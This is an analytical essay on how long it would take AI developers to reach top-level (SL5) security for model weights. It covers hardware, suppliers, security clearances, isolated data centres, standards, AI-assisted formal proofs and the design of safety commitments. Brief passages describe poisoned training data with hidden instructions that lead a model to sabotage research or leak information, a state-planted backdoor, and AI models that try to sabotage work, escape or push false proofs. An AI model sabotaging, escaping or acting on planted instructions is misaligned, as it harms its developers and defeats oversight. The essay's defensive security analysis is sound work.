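Manufacturers cannot add most of these features to a finished chip. A buyer has to ask for them while the architecture is still under discussion, and the designers have to include them before tapeout, when the finished design goes to the factory. Thiergart and colleagues write that such features take years to develop. They give no schedule to support this, but the recent history of one feature is consistent with the claim.

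That feature is confidential computing, which RAND's experts favoured in 2024 while it was still immature. NVIDIA, the largest maker of AI chips, had described a version for its H100 accelerator in August 2023. In March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues found that memory isolation and code checks on NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips still depended on the host's processor, and that commercial designs were not intended to withstand physical attacks. The commercial product therefore still fell short of SL5 more than two and a half years after the H100 announcement. That observed interval may overstate how long a determined effort would take, because NVIDIA had no published SL5 specification to design for during nearly all of it.

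A buyer also needs influence over the manufacturer. The Foundation for American Innovation observed that buyers have little leverage because so few companies make the key AI hardware. Shortages weaken their position further. A report by the security company Lava Labs, covered in SecurityWeek's *AI Data Centers Are Being Built Faster Than They Can Be Secured*, found that scarcity often leads new data centres to use less suitable processors with weaker isolation, and that the fast links between chips are often unencrypted. A developer that designs its own accelerators, as Google does, is in a better position but must still wait for the next design cycle.

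Software can replace some of the missing hardware. On current chips, an attacker who controls the host could combine several permitted operations into a sequence that leaks the weights. A research design called Ascend-CC has the chip's built-in software check that operations run in an approved order. Alternatively, the developer could restrict the chip to large, pre-checked blocks of operations, so that an attacker has no individual operations to recombine. Thiergart and colleagues note that this second method needs no help from the manufacturer but may be more complicated to run. It cannot make a chip resistant to physical attack, so the building and its guards would have to provide that protection until more resistant chips were available.

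The chip is also only one of thousands of parts. IAPS warned that attackers can tamper with cables, cooling equipment or power systems before anyone installs them, and considered parts made in China especially risky. The largest group of controls in Thiergart and colleagues' draft addresses this risk. A developer would continuously assess its suppliers, extend its security terms to their suppliers and beyond, test a sample of accelerators before accepting delivery, and examine critical components with techniques such as X-rays.

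A company can write these terms into a contract quickly, but the supplier then has to meet them, and replacing a Chinese part may require a factory elsewhere that makes it. Some of the best sources, including the US Trusted Foundry programme, which vets chip factories, and the strongest encryption devices certified by the National Security Agency, are available only to the government and its contractors. Thiergart said in 2025 that there was no time to bring the whole supply chain to the United States and that developers would need other safeguards to compensate. The later proposal by Thiergart and colleagues is therefore already a compromise to save time, and a version with a fully domestic supply chain would take even longer.

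### Vetting and security clearances

Clearances are the only part of the problem with good public statistics. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Security Clearance Process*, a US security clearance is a finding that a government employee or contractor may have access to classified information. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for people who hold clearances, reported average times for company employees in 2026 from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which handles most investigations. An initial Top Secret clearance took 243 days, with 20 to start the case, 97 to investigate and 126 to decide. A Secret clearance took 197 days.

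Eight months is much less than the "years" that premise 2 requires. Waits are still rising, according to ClearanceJobs, but the size of the rise is hard to judge because the agency has changed how it reports them. ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026) gave 227 days for Top Secret in the first quarter of fiscal year 2026, but that figure covered only the fastest 90 percent of cases, while the 243-day figure is an average of all cases.

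Older statistics on security clearance times are unreliable. *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), from the US Government Accountability Office, found that 86 percent of the timeliness data it analysed for fiscal 2024 was inaccurate, a third of it by 20 percent or more. Most of the errors came from a faulty calculation method, and much of the data officials gave Congress and the public between 2020 and 2024 understated how long clearances took. Officials said they had corrected the method for data from fiscal 2025 onwards, so the 2026 averages should be more accurate.

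The investigations themselves have become faster. The *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, which leads the reform of federal vetting, shows the time for high-risk cases, including Top Secret, falling from 157 days to 60. This figure again covers only the fastest 90 percent of cases. If the 60 days and ClearanceJobs' 97-day average described the same cases, the slowest tenth would have averaged about 430 days, since 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 430 = 97. The two groups of cases differ somewhat, because the council's figure covers government employees as well as company staff. The arithmetic still suggests that a minority of people wait far longer than the average, so a developer that needs a particular engineer as a custodian of the weights cannot plan around the average alone.

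The council also reported that about 80 percent of workers can start after a preliminary check of forms, fingerprints and a few records, although only about half of agencies supplied data. This check would be of little use for the most sensitive jobs at an AI company, because a top-priority state operation can plant a job candidate with a clean record.

For AI developers, eligibility is a bigger obstacle than speed. According to a separate RAND guide to federal vetting, an applicant needs a government agency as a sponsor and an official reason to see classified information. A private company's model weights are not classified, so an employee whose only job is to guard them does not qualify. The company would first need a suitable government contract or a new law, and the 243 days would begin only after that.

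Citizenship is another limit, because the government normally grants clearances only to US citizens. Thiergart said that a very high proportion of technical staff at the leading developers are not citizens, perhaps including people in critical positions whom the companies could not replace. The only supporting figure was an informal estimate that about 70 percent of technical staff at xAI were East Asian. That estimate doesn't show how many could hold a clearance, because it describes where people or their families come from rather than their citizenship. The general point is still plausible, given how widely AI companies recruit. A rule limiting the work to citizens could leave a developer without people it would need years to replace.

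Thiergart also called US clearances too slow for the industry. Waiting eight months before a new hire can do the job is a serious problem for a company that releases several models a year, but it does not mean that clearances determine when SL5 work must start. If a secure data centre took two years to build, for example, eight months of vetting could begin sixteen months into construction and still finish on time. The measured figures therefore support Thiergart's complaint about the daily burden of clearances much better than they support the premise that staffing is what makes SL5 slow.

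The SL5 Task Force is working on two ways around the problem. Its *Personnel Screening* describes a formal partnership in which the government would investigate and approve staff. This gives the strongest assurance but may depend on new legal powers. The alternative is a private system of five Sensitivity Levels. Everyone would fill in a disclosure form modelled on the government's, and people at the upper levels would also be interviewed, as would their references. Staff at the lowest level would be rescreened every 18 months and those at the top every 13. Only people at the top level could enter a Red Zone without an escort, and they would always have to go in pairs.

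A company could introduce private vetting faster because it needs no sponsor, but the company would have no access to government intelligence on who may be working for a foreign state. Thiergart and colleagues call private vetting inherently limited and leave open whether it is good enough for SL5. They also have no settled way to screen non-US citizens to an equal standard, and they expect privacy laws in California and Illinois to restrict staff monitoring. If private vetting turns out to be too weak, the lead time for staffing is the time needed to reach an agreement with the government.

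### Experienced staff and new working habits

SL5 also needs people who have defended systems against states. Even for SL3, RAND already recommended a security team of at least two dozen people or 5 percent of the workforce, whichever is larger, including at least one person with direct experience of capable state hackers. A company with 4,000 employees would need a team of 200. At SL4, the team should also be able to find previously unknown software flaws and know how intelligence agencies work. Few people have that background, and every serious developer would want to hire them at about the same time. RAND did not estimate how long it takes to recruit such a team.

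A company can withdraw access to weights in an afternoon, but research that depends on that access will stop unless the company has already built replacement tools. RAND's SL3 measures would allow at most 100 people to run their own code on the weights subject to an output limit, 50 to work with them directly on an isolated network, and 20 to make copies. RAND noted that many existing research tools, including popular software for finding faults in models and studying how they work, need full access to the weights and so fit none of its permitted arrangements. RAND's estimate of about a year for most of its urgent basic measures seems a reasonable guide to how long this change would take.

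Working inside an isolated network would be a larger change. Researchers could not run commands interactively inside a weight enclave, because every program must first be tested and signed. They would have more freedom in the rest of the secure network, where AI systems could also run experiments in confined environments. Phones, cameras, microphones and video calls would not be allowed in the Red Zone. Outside data, including training text and software libraries, would stay in a separate holding area until automated screening cleared it, and people would review doubtful cases.

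Staff need time to adapt to such a system. Researchers have to discover which routine tasks it makes impossible, and engineers have to write tools to replace them. Thiergart warned that the strict separation of information usual in US secret programmes would reduce AI companies' productivity too much, and that leading engineers would refuse to move to data centres in the desert. To address the second problem, the draft standard allows Red Zone offices in cities, connected to the distant data centre by encrypted lines. This works only if the lines are safe against a state attacker, which the draft leaves open. If they aren't, a developer would have to either persuade its researchers to move or have them work without direct access to its best models.

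A research team could start forming new habits before the new building exists by working for a few months on a small isolated network with current chips and finding out what breaks. Of the changes that Thiergart and colleagues describe as slow, this is probably the cheapest to start early, and much of what the team learns would still be useful if the specification changed.

Screening incoming data is different because nobody yet knows how to do it reliably. An attacker can hide instructions or harmful examples in ordinary-looking text, code or images, and a model that reads them may then sabotage research or leak information. Thiergart and colleagues require a holding area and investment in detection, but acknowledge that the best current methods are inadequate against sophisticated attackers and that a solution needs research breakthroughs. A developer can build the holding area on schedule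 but cannot predict when reliable detection will be possible, so starting early does not guarantee that screening will be ready in time.

### Lead times side by side

Most of this work can run in parallel, so the finish date depends on the slowest necessary item. That is likely to be the data centre or its power supply for a developer without a suitable site, and probably the chips for a developer that has one. Even so, Thiergart argued in May 2025 that the whole infrastructure effort needed to happen within one to two years, and thought this still possible with great effort, although work had probably started about three years late. Thiergart expects to lead such a programme and so has reason to be optimistic, but the estimate is a useful check on the five-year figure, because a first version might take two or three years if developers accept imperfect chips, foreign suppliers and private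 vetting, and protect against the weaknesses in other ways.

In the table, "measured" means that somebody recorded how long real cases took, and "asserted" means that experts gave a judgement.

| Item | Lead time | Can a developer add it later? | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| New isolated data centre | Well over a year for construction alone | Only by emptying and rebuilding a hall, or building a new one | Asserted, in Harris and Harris's interviews |
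| Large gas plant for a new site | Five to seven years, or just over two without bottlenecks | Yes, but the site stays short of power until then | Asserted, by energy specialists |
| Chips that protect weights from their host | "Years"; commercial chips still fell short over two and a half years after NVIDIA's 2023 announcement | No, except for some software substitutes | Asserted by Thiergart and colleagues, with one observed interval |
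| Trusted suppliers | Years | Partly: contracts change quickly, factories do not | Asserted by Thiergart and colleagues |
| US government clearances | 243 days for Top Secret, 197 for Secret, on average | Yes, if an agency sponsors the applicant | Measured, in DCSA figures reported by ClearanceJobs |
| Fewer people with access to weights | Up to about a year | Yes, once replacement tools exist | Asserted by RAND |
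| Research habits for an isolated network | Years | Yes, but with lost productivity while staff learn | Asserted by Thiergart and colleagues; a small trial could test it |
| Reliable detection of malicious data | Unknown | Only after research breakthroughs | An open research problem |

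## Preparing the option to secure models without yet using it

A developer can prepare for SL5 before working at that level. It can pay early for the parts that take years, such as a shielded building, chips with the right features and trustworthy suppliers, and put off the restrictions that would slow its researchers down. Those restrictions include cutting the research network off from the internet, and the limits on remote work and travel that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think a company might need to protect research ideas from states. Security specialists call this optionality, meaning the ability to adopt a protection quickly without having adopted it yet.

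A developer that commits to adopting SL5 by January 2029 accepts the restrictions from that date, whatever its models can do by then. If it commits only to having the option ready, it can decide in 2029, when it will know more about its models and about who is attacking it. Colleagues who disagree about the danger can still agree to pay for the shielding. The slow work takes just as long in both cases, so the latest start date is the same, but the developer can begin before deciding whether it will ever accept the restrictions.

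A developer has to do some of the costly preparation before it decides to switch to an isolated network. Researchers need practice to work well on such a network, and vetted staff need to be in their jobs already. A developer that has prepared only the building would need much longer to use the option than it expects.

### Six months from decision to protection

According to Thiergart and colleagues, the SL5 Task Force wants leading developers to be able to activate SL5 within six months of deciding they need it. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a page from the Institute for Security and Technology, the think tank where the group began, gives a target of three to six months. The institute's staff profile *Lisa Thiergart* gives one to three. Neither page is dated, so it is unclear whether the target has lengthened over time. All three figures are goals, and testing them would require a working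 prototype.

A Top Secret clearance took 243 days on average in 2026, which is longer than the six-month activation period. A developer that relies on government vetting would therefore have to clear its staff before deciding to activate SL5, and keep them cleared while it waits. The same applies to anything else that takes longer than six months. The activation period is long enough to move the weights, turn on the limits on outgoing data and withdraw people's access, but not to order a missing component.

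A developer that has prepared the option needs to foresee the danger six months ahead instead of three years ahead. That is a large gain, because professional forecasters can revise a predicted date by a year in under three months. But the developer still has to forecast, because a thief already inside the ordinary network can copy the weights while the company is preparing to move them. To be safe, the developer has to activate SL5 before it trains the model that a state would most want to steal. On its page, however, the institute considers it likely that on the default path AI will automate AI research before anyone reaches SL5.

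Nobody knows how much activating SL5 would slow research. MATS's *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, a call for research fellows, includes a plan to measure how productive researchers are behind an air gap. That measurement may be as useful as the group's prototype data centre, since executives who know how much the restrictions reduce productivity can decide faster. In May 2025, Thiergart raised the more basic question of whether developers could continue inference, which means running trained models to answer requests, at SL5 at all. If they can't, activating SL5 would mean giving up the income from the protected model.

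### Nevo's national sprint

Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 report, wanted the US government to create this option. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025), Nevo's essay for the think tank Institute for Progress, proposed a two- to three-year programme, coordinated by the White House, covering hardware, software, staff, buildings and security operations. If AI became important enough to national security, agencies or companies could then deploy the results, either voluntarily or because the government required it.

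The plan for buildings has three stages. The Defense and Energy departments and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of NIST, would first study whether an SL5 data centre is feasible, check whether any existing site could be converted, and work out the construction requirements and legal powers. One of the departments would then fund small pilot facilities that run trained models but do not train new ones. Engineers would use the pilots to test components and train staff, and agencies could run sensitive work there. In an emergency, the pilots would also house any model found after training to need far stronger protection.

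Full-scale construction would follow only if the pilots succeeded. Nevo expected it to cost tens of billions of dollars. The government would own the facilities and run them with private partners, as the Energy Department does with its national laboratories.

This order limits the money at risk, because the government can stop after the study or the pilots. But it takes longer than doing everything at once. Nevo set no dates for the separate stages, and Harris and Harris estimate that construction alone takes well over a year, so a study, a pilot and a full build in sequence would be hard to fit into two to three years.

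Some of the smaller proposals would reduce lead times more directly. Nevo suggested a reserve of critical AI components, modelled on the US petroleum reserve, so that a sudden programme would not have to wait for suppliers. The government would also help chip companies use tamper-resistance technology, including some it has not yet shared. Under another proposal, the National Security Agency, Cyber Command and the CIA would test the defences of strategically important AI systems by attacking them every quarter, using secret software flaws, physical break-ins and insiders' passwords.

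Nevo argued that creating the option does not in itself slow AI progress. That is mostly true of studies, standards and testing, but less true of buildings, because a pilot takes scarce chips, electricity and experienced security engineers away from other uses.

### A data centre that only runs finished models

In August 2026 RAND published *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, which describes a design much like the pilots Nevo had wanted. The facility would protect the weights, the algorithms and the users' data. It is strictly separated into partitions connected by data diodes, which are hardware links that carry data in only one direction. A simple diode is an optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. An attacker who sends a malicious request in through a diode cannot get anything out through it. Answers must leave by a separate route, which the operator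 can restrict and monitor.

Engineers have formally verified the rules for passing data between partitions, meaning they have a mathematical proof that the rules work as specified. RAND would take a similar approach, working down from the general concept to the individual circuits and leaving out every feature the job doesn't require.

*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, a March talk by a RAND researcher and a consultant (Comer and Young, 2026), showed how engineers might arrive at a design like this. Comer and Young used a method from safety engineering that starts with the losses to prevent and only later considers particular attackers and defences. They listed the steps the data centre had to perform, cut every step they could, and set constraints on the rest. The result was a facility with custom equipment, fixed software, no networking and as few people on site as possible. Its users would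 have to accept delays and interruptions. They concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose data centre has "limited upside".

RAND's view apparently changed a great deal between 2024 and 2026. In 2024, RAND ruled out SL5 for the time being and called for more research before anyone could use a model in production at that level. It recommended developing a device that would hold the weights and offer only a narrow interface to them. In 2026, it wrote that builders could already construct a secure inference data centre with proven technologies.

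Part of the change is real progress on design, because running models for users was the gap RAND had identified. But RAND also made the problem easier. In 2024 it assumed models would have to be constantly available online, as commercial customers expect. The 2026 facility has limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, and RAND recommends it only for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. The two verdicts are therefore compatible, and a company that wants to serve millions of customers at SL5 is still not much closer to doing so.

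The design also does not cover the main case for SL5, which is a company that has nearly automated its own research. Such a company constantly trains new models and changes its code, so it would have to run its experiments outside this facility, which runs finished models on software that stays the same. RAND warned in 2024 that a well-protected system achieves little if a less secure copy of the weights exists, and the place that trained the model is likely to have held one. An inference facility can shorten the time such copies are exposed, but it cannot protect a model that a state has already stolen from the training cluster.

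The claim of "proven technologies" is also about feasibility, not speed. RAND advised beginning detailed design and prototyping, so an owner who accepts the claim must still do that work before construction, and then find a site, power and vetted staff.

### US standards work in 2026

Published standards would make the option cheaper, because architects and suppliers could work to one specification for many customers. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for technical standards for high-security AI data centres, and NIST published a first draft in July 2026. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (SP 800-239; Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) compares AI data centres with scientific supercomputers, for which NIST already has security guidance, and finds that established standards and best practices specifically for AI data centres are lacking.

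Guo and Tomlinson's draft covers the computing environment, meaning how people reach the system, how operators manage it, and how it computes and stores data. It leaves the site perimeter, the building, power and cooling, suppliers and staff to a related project. NIST has therefore started with many things operators can change fairly quickly, and has yet to address most of the long-lead items. The draft also concentrates on facilities that many customers share and that answer outside requests, which is almost the opposite of RAND's design. It recommends building security in from the start, and mentions that some high-security sites could limit how fast data enters and leaves.

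Work on the missing parts is under way. The programme for a July workshop held by NIST (2026) includes talks on a RAND standard for SL3, the SL5 Task Force's draft, a broader CAISI framework for data-centre security, and AI705, which adapts for AI the government's rules for rooms where classified information is handled. A developer planning a building in December 2026 can draw on all this work, but the final rules may differ.

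The NIST draft is voluntary. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, points out that earlier NIST publications became requirements for government contractors. The catalogue of controls that Thiergart and colleagues adapted is one of them. The draft could therefore become a condition of selling AI to the government, though its content is too modest to bring anyone near SL5.

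### What AI can speed up

RAND's design depends on small, purpose-built software that engineers can prove correct. AI can write such code quickly, but operators have to trust the code, and Thiergart and colleagues count AI models that try to sabotage research or escape among the threats. With formal proof, operators don't have to trust the author as much, because an independent program checks every step. A mistaken or dishonest AI can still waste time, but it cannot get a false proof accepted.

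Such proofs used to take an enormous amount of work. The best-known example is seL4, a small operating-system core whose security properties have been proved. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) puts it at 8,700 lines of C code, supported by about 200,000 lines of proof. The original project took about 20 person-years, according to *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026), in which He, Li and colleagues tried to automate the work. Their language model suggests the next step of a proof, other tools repair bad suggestions and discard dead ends, and the search continues from the most promising position. The system proved up to 77.6 percent of the seL4 theorems in their test. When experts worked with it, their proof-writing effort fell by 71 percent on average.

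If all 20 person-years had gone into writing proofs, a saving of that size would leave about six. The real saving would be smaller, because people also had to write the specification, which describes what the software should do. On the other hand, He and colleagues used small models, and AI has improved greatly since. *Fewer Assumptions by Design* (2026) reports that the best combination of 2025 models and tools solved more than 80 percent of a benchmark of 849 proof tasks from eight verified software projects.

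Faster proofs shorten a security programme only if verification was delaying the rest of it. If verification takes 18 months and runs alongside 24 months of construction, cutting it to five months would save money but the building would not open any sooner. Faster verification is more likely to save time on chips, because designers must check a chip before sending it to the factory. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026) describes AI systems that propose intermediate steps for these checks, while conventional tools still provide the guarantee. These systems could let designers send a chip to the factory sooner, although manufacturing would take as long as before.

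AI may help more after the building opens. Formal proof is best suited to software that rarely changes, because the proofs have to be redone after each change. If AI can redo them overnight, an operator could update the software much more often without giving up the guarantee, and SL5 would become more practical for research.

Proofs don't cover everything an attacker could use. People have to decide what the specification should forbid, and a proof about software usually assumes that the chip underneath behaves correctly. It gives no protection against a bribed guard or a radio signal leaking through a wall. Construction, power connections, background checks and negotiations with the government depend on physical work and other people's decisions, so AI can speed up the paperwork but not much else. Guo and Tomlinson warn that AI also makes new attacks faster to develop and cheaper to carry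 out, which could bring the need date forward.

### What the option is worth

An example with invented numbers shows when preparation pays. Making a planned data centre ready for SL5 adds $1.5 billion to its price, and keeping the option usable costs the developer $200 million a year for vetted staff, rehearsals and replacement parts. Over five years the option costs $2.5 billion, whether or not the developer uses it. The data centre does ordinary work until the developer exercises the option.

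Without the option, the developer would need three years instead of six months to reach SL5 once it decided to. It would have to empty and rebuild the finished hall for $2.5 billion. During the extra two and a half years, it would have to either risk theft or hold back its best model. If either costs $3 billion a year, starting late would cost $2.5 billion + (2.5 years × $3 billion per year) = $10 billion.

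Preparing the option costs $2.5 billion and saves $10 billion if the need arises after the preparation is finished. It is therefore worth buying if the chance of needing it is above 25 percent. At 40 percent, the expected cost of a late start is $4 billion.

Most of the $10 billion comes from the delay, so the answer depends heavily on what a year of exposure costs, which is the number people know least about. The option is also cheap here because the hall brings in revenue in the meantime. To be worth building, a dedicated facility costing tens of billions of dollars would need a much higher chance of use, or enough government work to fill it until then.

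### Who would pay for the option and use it

An option that nobody is bound to use may never get funded. Nevo gave two reasons why companies spend too little on security, and both apply to paying for this option. A company suffers only part of the harm when someone steals or sabotages its model, and it falls behind if it spends heavily while its competitors do not. Suppose that $2 billion of the $3 billion yearly cost in the example falls on other people. A late start then costs the company only $5 billion, so the option breaks even for the company at a 50 percent chance of use. If the chance were 40 percent, the company would rationally refuse to buy the option, even though it is well worth its price to society.

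A company might also buy the option and then never use it. The restrictions hurt a developer most when it is close to automating its research and a rival is close behind, which is also when a state has the most reason to attack. Executives could always find a reason to wait another month. In the example, if the chance of needing SL5 is 40 percent but the company would activate it in only half of those cases, the expected saving falls to $2 billion, less than the option costs. Under the draft standard, each developer chooses the capability threshold at which its models need SL5, so the company that would lose the most from activating SL5 also decides when to activate it.

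Supporters of optionality reasonably reply that a government can hardly require a protection that nobody can provide. Once a working facility exists, officials can see what it costs and require it of everyone, which also removes the disadvantage of going first. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues) examines several ways to make security binding, including regulation, federal authorisation and industry certification. However, the supporters' argument holds only if somebody pays for the first facility without being required to.

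A company could instead commit to preparing the option without committing to use it. Anthropic publishes some of its safety goals partly as a "forcing function", a way to make an organisation do work it would otherwise put off. A public promise to finish a shielded hall by a certain date could work the same way, and outsiders could check it more easily than a promise to be secure. The first promise would help get the option funded, but the company would need a second, tied to a capability threshold, to make sure it used the hall.

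## How a written commitment is supposed to start work early

According to Premise 4, developers will not start slow security work unprompted, mainly because much of the harm from a theft would fall on other people.

### Why a developer might wait

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by an international group of experts, companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Harm from a state operation can be all three. Nevo gave the example of a foreign state that hides a backdoor, or secret way in, inside an American company's AI system for use in a future war. The backdoor would not affect the company's profits until the war came.

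The company bears the expense and delay itself, starting immediately. Ladish guessed in his 2024 talk that SL5 would take about a third of the total budget of an AI company, or of the AI division of a larger one, and warned that this estimate was not well calibrated. Aschenbrenner, in *Lock Down the Labs*, the security chapter of his manifesto, used a 10 percent slowdown as an unmeasured example. He argued that such a slowdown might hurt one company against its competitors, but that the country would be better off if every company accepted it, because America would keep 90 percent of its pace as an advantage over China instead of losing all of it to theft.

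Even a 10 percent slowdown matters in a close race. Suppose a company is three months ahead of its nearest rival and both are moving at the same speed. If only the leader slows down by 10 percent, it loses 1.2 months of its lead each year, and the rival catches up in two and a half years. If both slow down, the leader stays ahead, but neither can easily check whether the other has slowed down. *AI companies aren't planning to secure*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, points out that a developer cannot simply demonstrate its security level even if it wants to, so its competitors will reasonably suspect it of cutting corners. *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases* concludes that a responsible company without a huge lead cannot spend its resources very differently from its rivals.

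According to *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, safety researchers may not push for an early start either, since state-proof security would slow their work a lot too. Harris and Harris observed that nobody is yet factoring in the military importance of superintelligence, which makes security spending hard to justify now.

However, a company has a commercial reason to protect its weights even without a public promise. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, warns that theft can put a developer's whole business at risk.

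How much a developer cares should depend on the thief, though. A foreign company that sells a cheap copy of the model takes customers away, but an intelligence service that secretly uses it for weapons research or hacking does not, and the developer may never find out. Commercial value is therefore a good reason to keep out criminals and competitors, but a weaker reason to spend billions keeping out a spy agency. This fits Ladish's expectation that commercial incentives would lead companies to reach SL3 and perhaps SL4. One exception is that very strong security might make a company the US government's preferred supplier, a possibility that *AI companies aren't planning to secure* mentions in a footnote.

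Ladish and Aschenbrenner both described the burden of working under top-level security, not the smaller burden of preparing for it. The incentive argument is therefore a much better explanation for a company not adopting SL5 early than for its failing to prepare. Companies may neglect even cheap preparations, such as reserving land, because the work is nobody's main job and no customer is asking for it. A written commitment has a better chance of correcting this inattention than of making a company act against its own interests.

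### From a document to a building

The idea that a published policy could drive this work goes back to METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), which set out the model for the first safety frameworks. METR argued that writing such a policy makes a developer decide which capabilities its current protections could not handle and what it would need instead. The developer then knows which protections are most urgent to "plan ahead for". The policy also commits the developer to getting those protections to work if it wants to keep building more capable models.

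Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea and joined Anthropic in January 2025, later described the mechanism more modestly. Once a company has said publicly that a certain kind of model isn't safe without a certain protection, falling short would be embarrassing, so its employees will work hard to avoid it. On this account, the commitment can help even if it can be broken.

Many people have a say in the site for an isolated data centre, for example. The security team knows why the company needs one site large enough for its biggest training run. But the property team finds the land, the energy team negotiates the power supply, the finance department approves the spending and the research managers decide how big the computers must be. These people report to different managers, and each has more pressing work.

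When senior management sets the site as a goal in writing, everyone knows about the goal and knows that the others do too. The property team no longer has to wonder whether the security team's request is serious, or whether finance will reject it. If someone proposes to use the land for an ordinary data hall, a security engineer can point to the document and take the matter to senior management. Karnofsky thought most of the force of Anthropic's policy came from this kind of friction. Anthropic gives a similar reason for publishing its current goals, many of which need people in different departments to coordinate.

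The document also helps with budgets and hiring. Painter (2025) explained in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* that company leaders see the teams building more capable models as essential to the company, and security as nice to have but unrelated to the product. A policy that ties future models to security makes leaders realise that security could become the "rate-limiting step", the slowest step that holds up the rest. A security manager who asks for 20 more engineers can then present them as a way to keep the next model on schedule.

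Finally, somebody is accountable for a missed goal. Karnofsky expected that missing one would embarrass the company, annoy its leaders and hurt the performance reviews of those responsible. He admitted that this was a weaker incentive than having to stop training new models.

Most of these steps would also work with an internal plan signed by the chief executive. Publishing the plan adds the risk of embarrassment and makes it harder for executives to drop the goal quietly when it becomes inconvenient. The case for a public commitment therefore depends on how much a company minds looking bad, which probably varies a good deal.

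There is little direct evidence that written commitments make companies start security work early. Painter, METR's policy director, said he had seen such policies lead companies to hire and spend on security in ways he thought they otherwise would not have. He has advised many developers and is well placed to notice. But METR invented these policies, and companies that agree to write one may already have been planning to hire. The *International AI Safety Report* found limited evidence on how effective voluntary safety measures are in the long term. Anthropic credits its policy with better filters against requests about weapons, but those filters are software, which a company can improve in months.

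### Four kinds of commitment

Companies can promise a security outcome, such as being secure against attacks by states, or inputs, such as money, staff and sites. They can also promise to reach particular milestones by particular dates, or to stop development if the protections aren't ready.

Suppose a company writes its commitment in January 2027. It expects to need an isolated data centre by January 2031. The work takes three years once the company has a site, so it must reserve the site by January 2028. The dates and amounts below are invented.

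| Kind of commitment | Example | When outsiders could first catch a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | "Our weights will be secure against top-tier states by January 2031." | January 2031, if at all |
| Inputs | "We will spend $200 million a year on a secure facility, starting in 2027." | End of 2027, if the company publishes its spending |
| Dated milestone | "We will reserve a suitable site by January 2028." | January 2028 |
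| Stop if unready | "We will not train a model that can automate AI research until the facility works." | When the company trains such a model |

Only the spending promise and the milestone require the company to do anything before construction has to start. A company that has promised only the outcome can let January 2028 pass without a site and still say it is on track. Even in 2031, outsiders would struggle to judge whether it had kept the promise, because nobody can easily test a facility against a top-priority state operation, and successful thefts often stay secret.

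A spending promise takes effect early, but the money may go to the wrong things. The company could spend all $200 million on monitoring software and still have no land. A milestone is more specific, so it is more likely to become outdated, for example if the final building rules call for a larger site than the current draft does. Reserving land is a good milestone partly because the company can usually give up a reservation at modest cost, whereas it would be stuck with a half-finished building. The example also combines two kinds of commitment, an input (the site) and a date (January 2028).

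A promise to stop can also, in principle, get work started early, because managers who expect the company to keep it will want to avoid the pause. Suppose each month of pausing would cost $500 million, and each month's delay in starting construction of the site lengthens the pause by a month. If the managers are certain the company will keep its promise, a month's delay costs $500 million, and they will hurry. If they think there is only a 10 percent chance that it will, the expected cost is $50 million, and they may decide their time is better spent on the next model.

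There are good reasons to put that chance low. Painter thought it quite likely that developers would feel pressure to break their own limits because others were breaking theirs. METR's original proposal allowed a company to carry on if it believed that its rivals' progress posed an unacceptable risk and it had tried everything else, including campaigning for regulation, but it would have to tell its staff, board and government that it was no longer developing AI safely. *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases* predicted that no leading developer would pause for years by itself, since that would end its chances of staying at the frontier. It also argued that the more responsible companies probably shouldn't pause, because they can use their models to reduce the risks from other companies' models.

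The same post suggested that a company that did want to bind itself could make its promise more believable by explaining clearly when it would pause and asking its employees to hold it to that, or by appointing someone to judge whether it had complied. No AI company had done either when the post appeared in January 2025, and the post cited this as some evidence that none would go through with such a costly pause.

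Promises to stop are also harder on small companies. Painter mentioned developers with fewer than 30 employees. A company that size might have to halt its research and move the whole team to security work to meet the requirements, while a large company could pay for the same work without stopping anything else.

### Triggers that come too late

Most safety frameworks use the if-then rule. In the full form that Karnofsky (2024) described, the rule also commits the developer to delay if necessary. The rule works well for a protection that takes weeks to put in place. If the protection takes three years and the company starts only when a model crosses the capability threshold, the protection will be three years late.

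In 2023, METR recognised that AI able to automate AI research might require advances in information security that would take a long and unpredictable time. It suggested that a policy could commit the developer to pause indefinitely until those advances arrived. If the developer does not really pause, it will have a model worth stealing before its security is ready. *AI companies aren't planning to secure* raises this problem with the leading developers' frameworks and says that their plans "aren't self-implementing". Drawing on conversations with security specialists, the post adds that reaching SL5 in less than about two years is probably too expensive.

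The late trigger follows from what made if-then commitments attractive. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) presents them as a way to prepare for dangerous capabilities without unnecessarily slowing new technology. METR hoped they would appeal both to people who feared AI and to people who thought it too early to worry. Painter argued more bluntly that people who think the dangers are far away, or nonsense, have no reason to object, because if they are right the policy will never require anything. But somebody has to pay for long-lead items, such as buildings, before anyone knows whether the sceptics are right. The sceptics therefore have to agree to spend money on a danger they don't believe in, which the if-then rule was a way to avoid asking of them.

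A company can still use its own policy to work backwards from its forecast to a latest start date. Painter described the policies as producing a kind of roadmap in this way. But the policy does not require anyone to calculate this date, and a manager who would rather wait can always choose a later forecast.

One fix is to set the trigger lower, so that a model reaches it well before it becomes dangerous. METR did ask for tests that catch early warning signs. But a lower trigger gives less warning when AI is improving faster, which is when the developer most needs it. A developer that wanted three years' warning might set its trigger 45 points below the dangerous level on the combined test score that METR tracked at Anthropic. That would give three years at the pace of 15 points a year that held before October 2025, but about 19 months at the later pace of 29 points a year.

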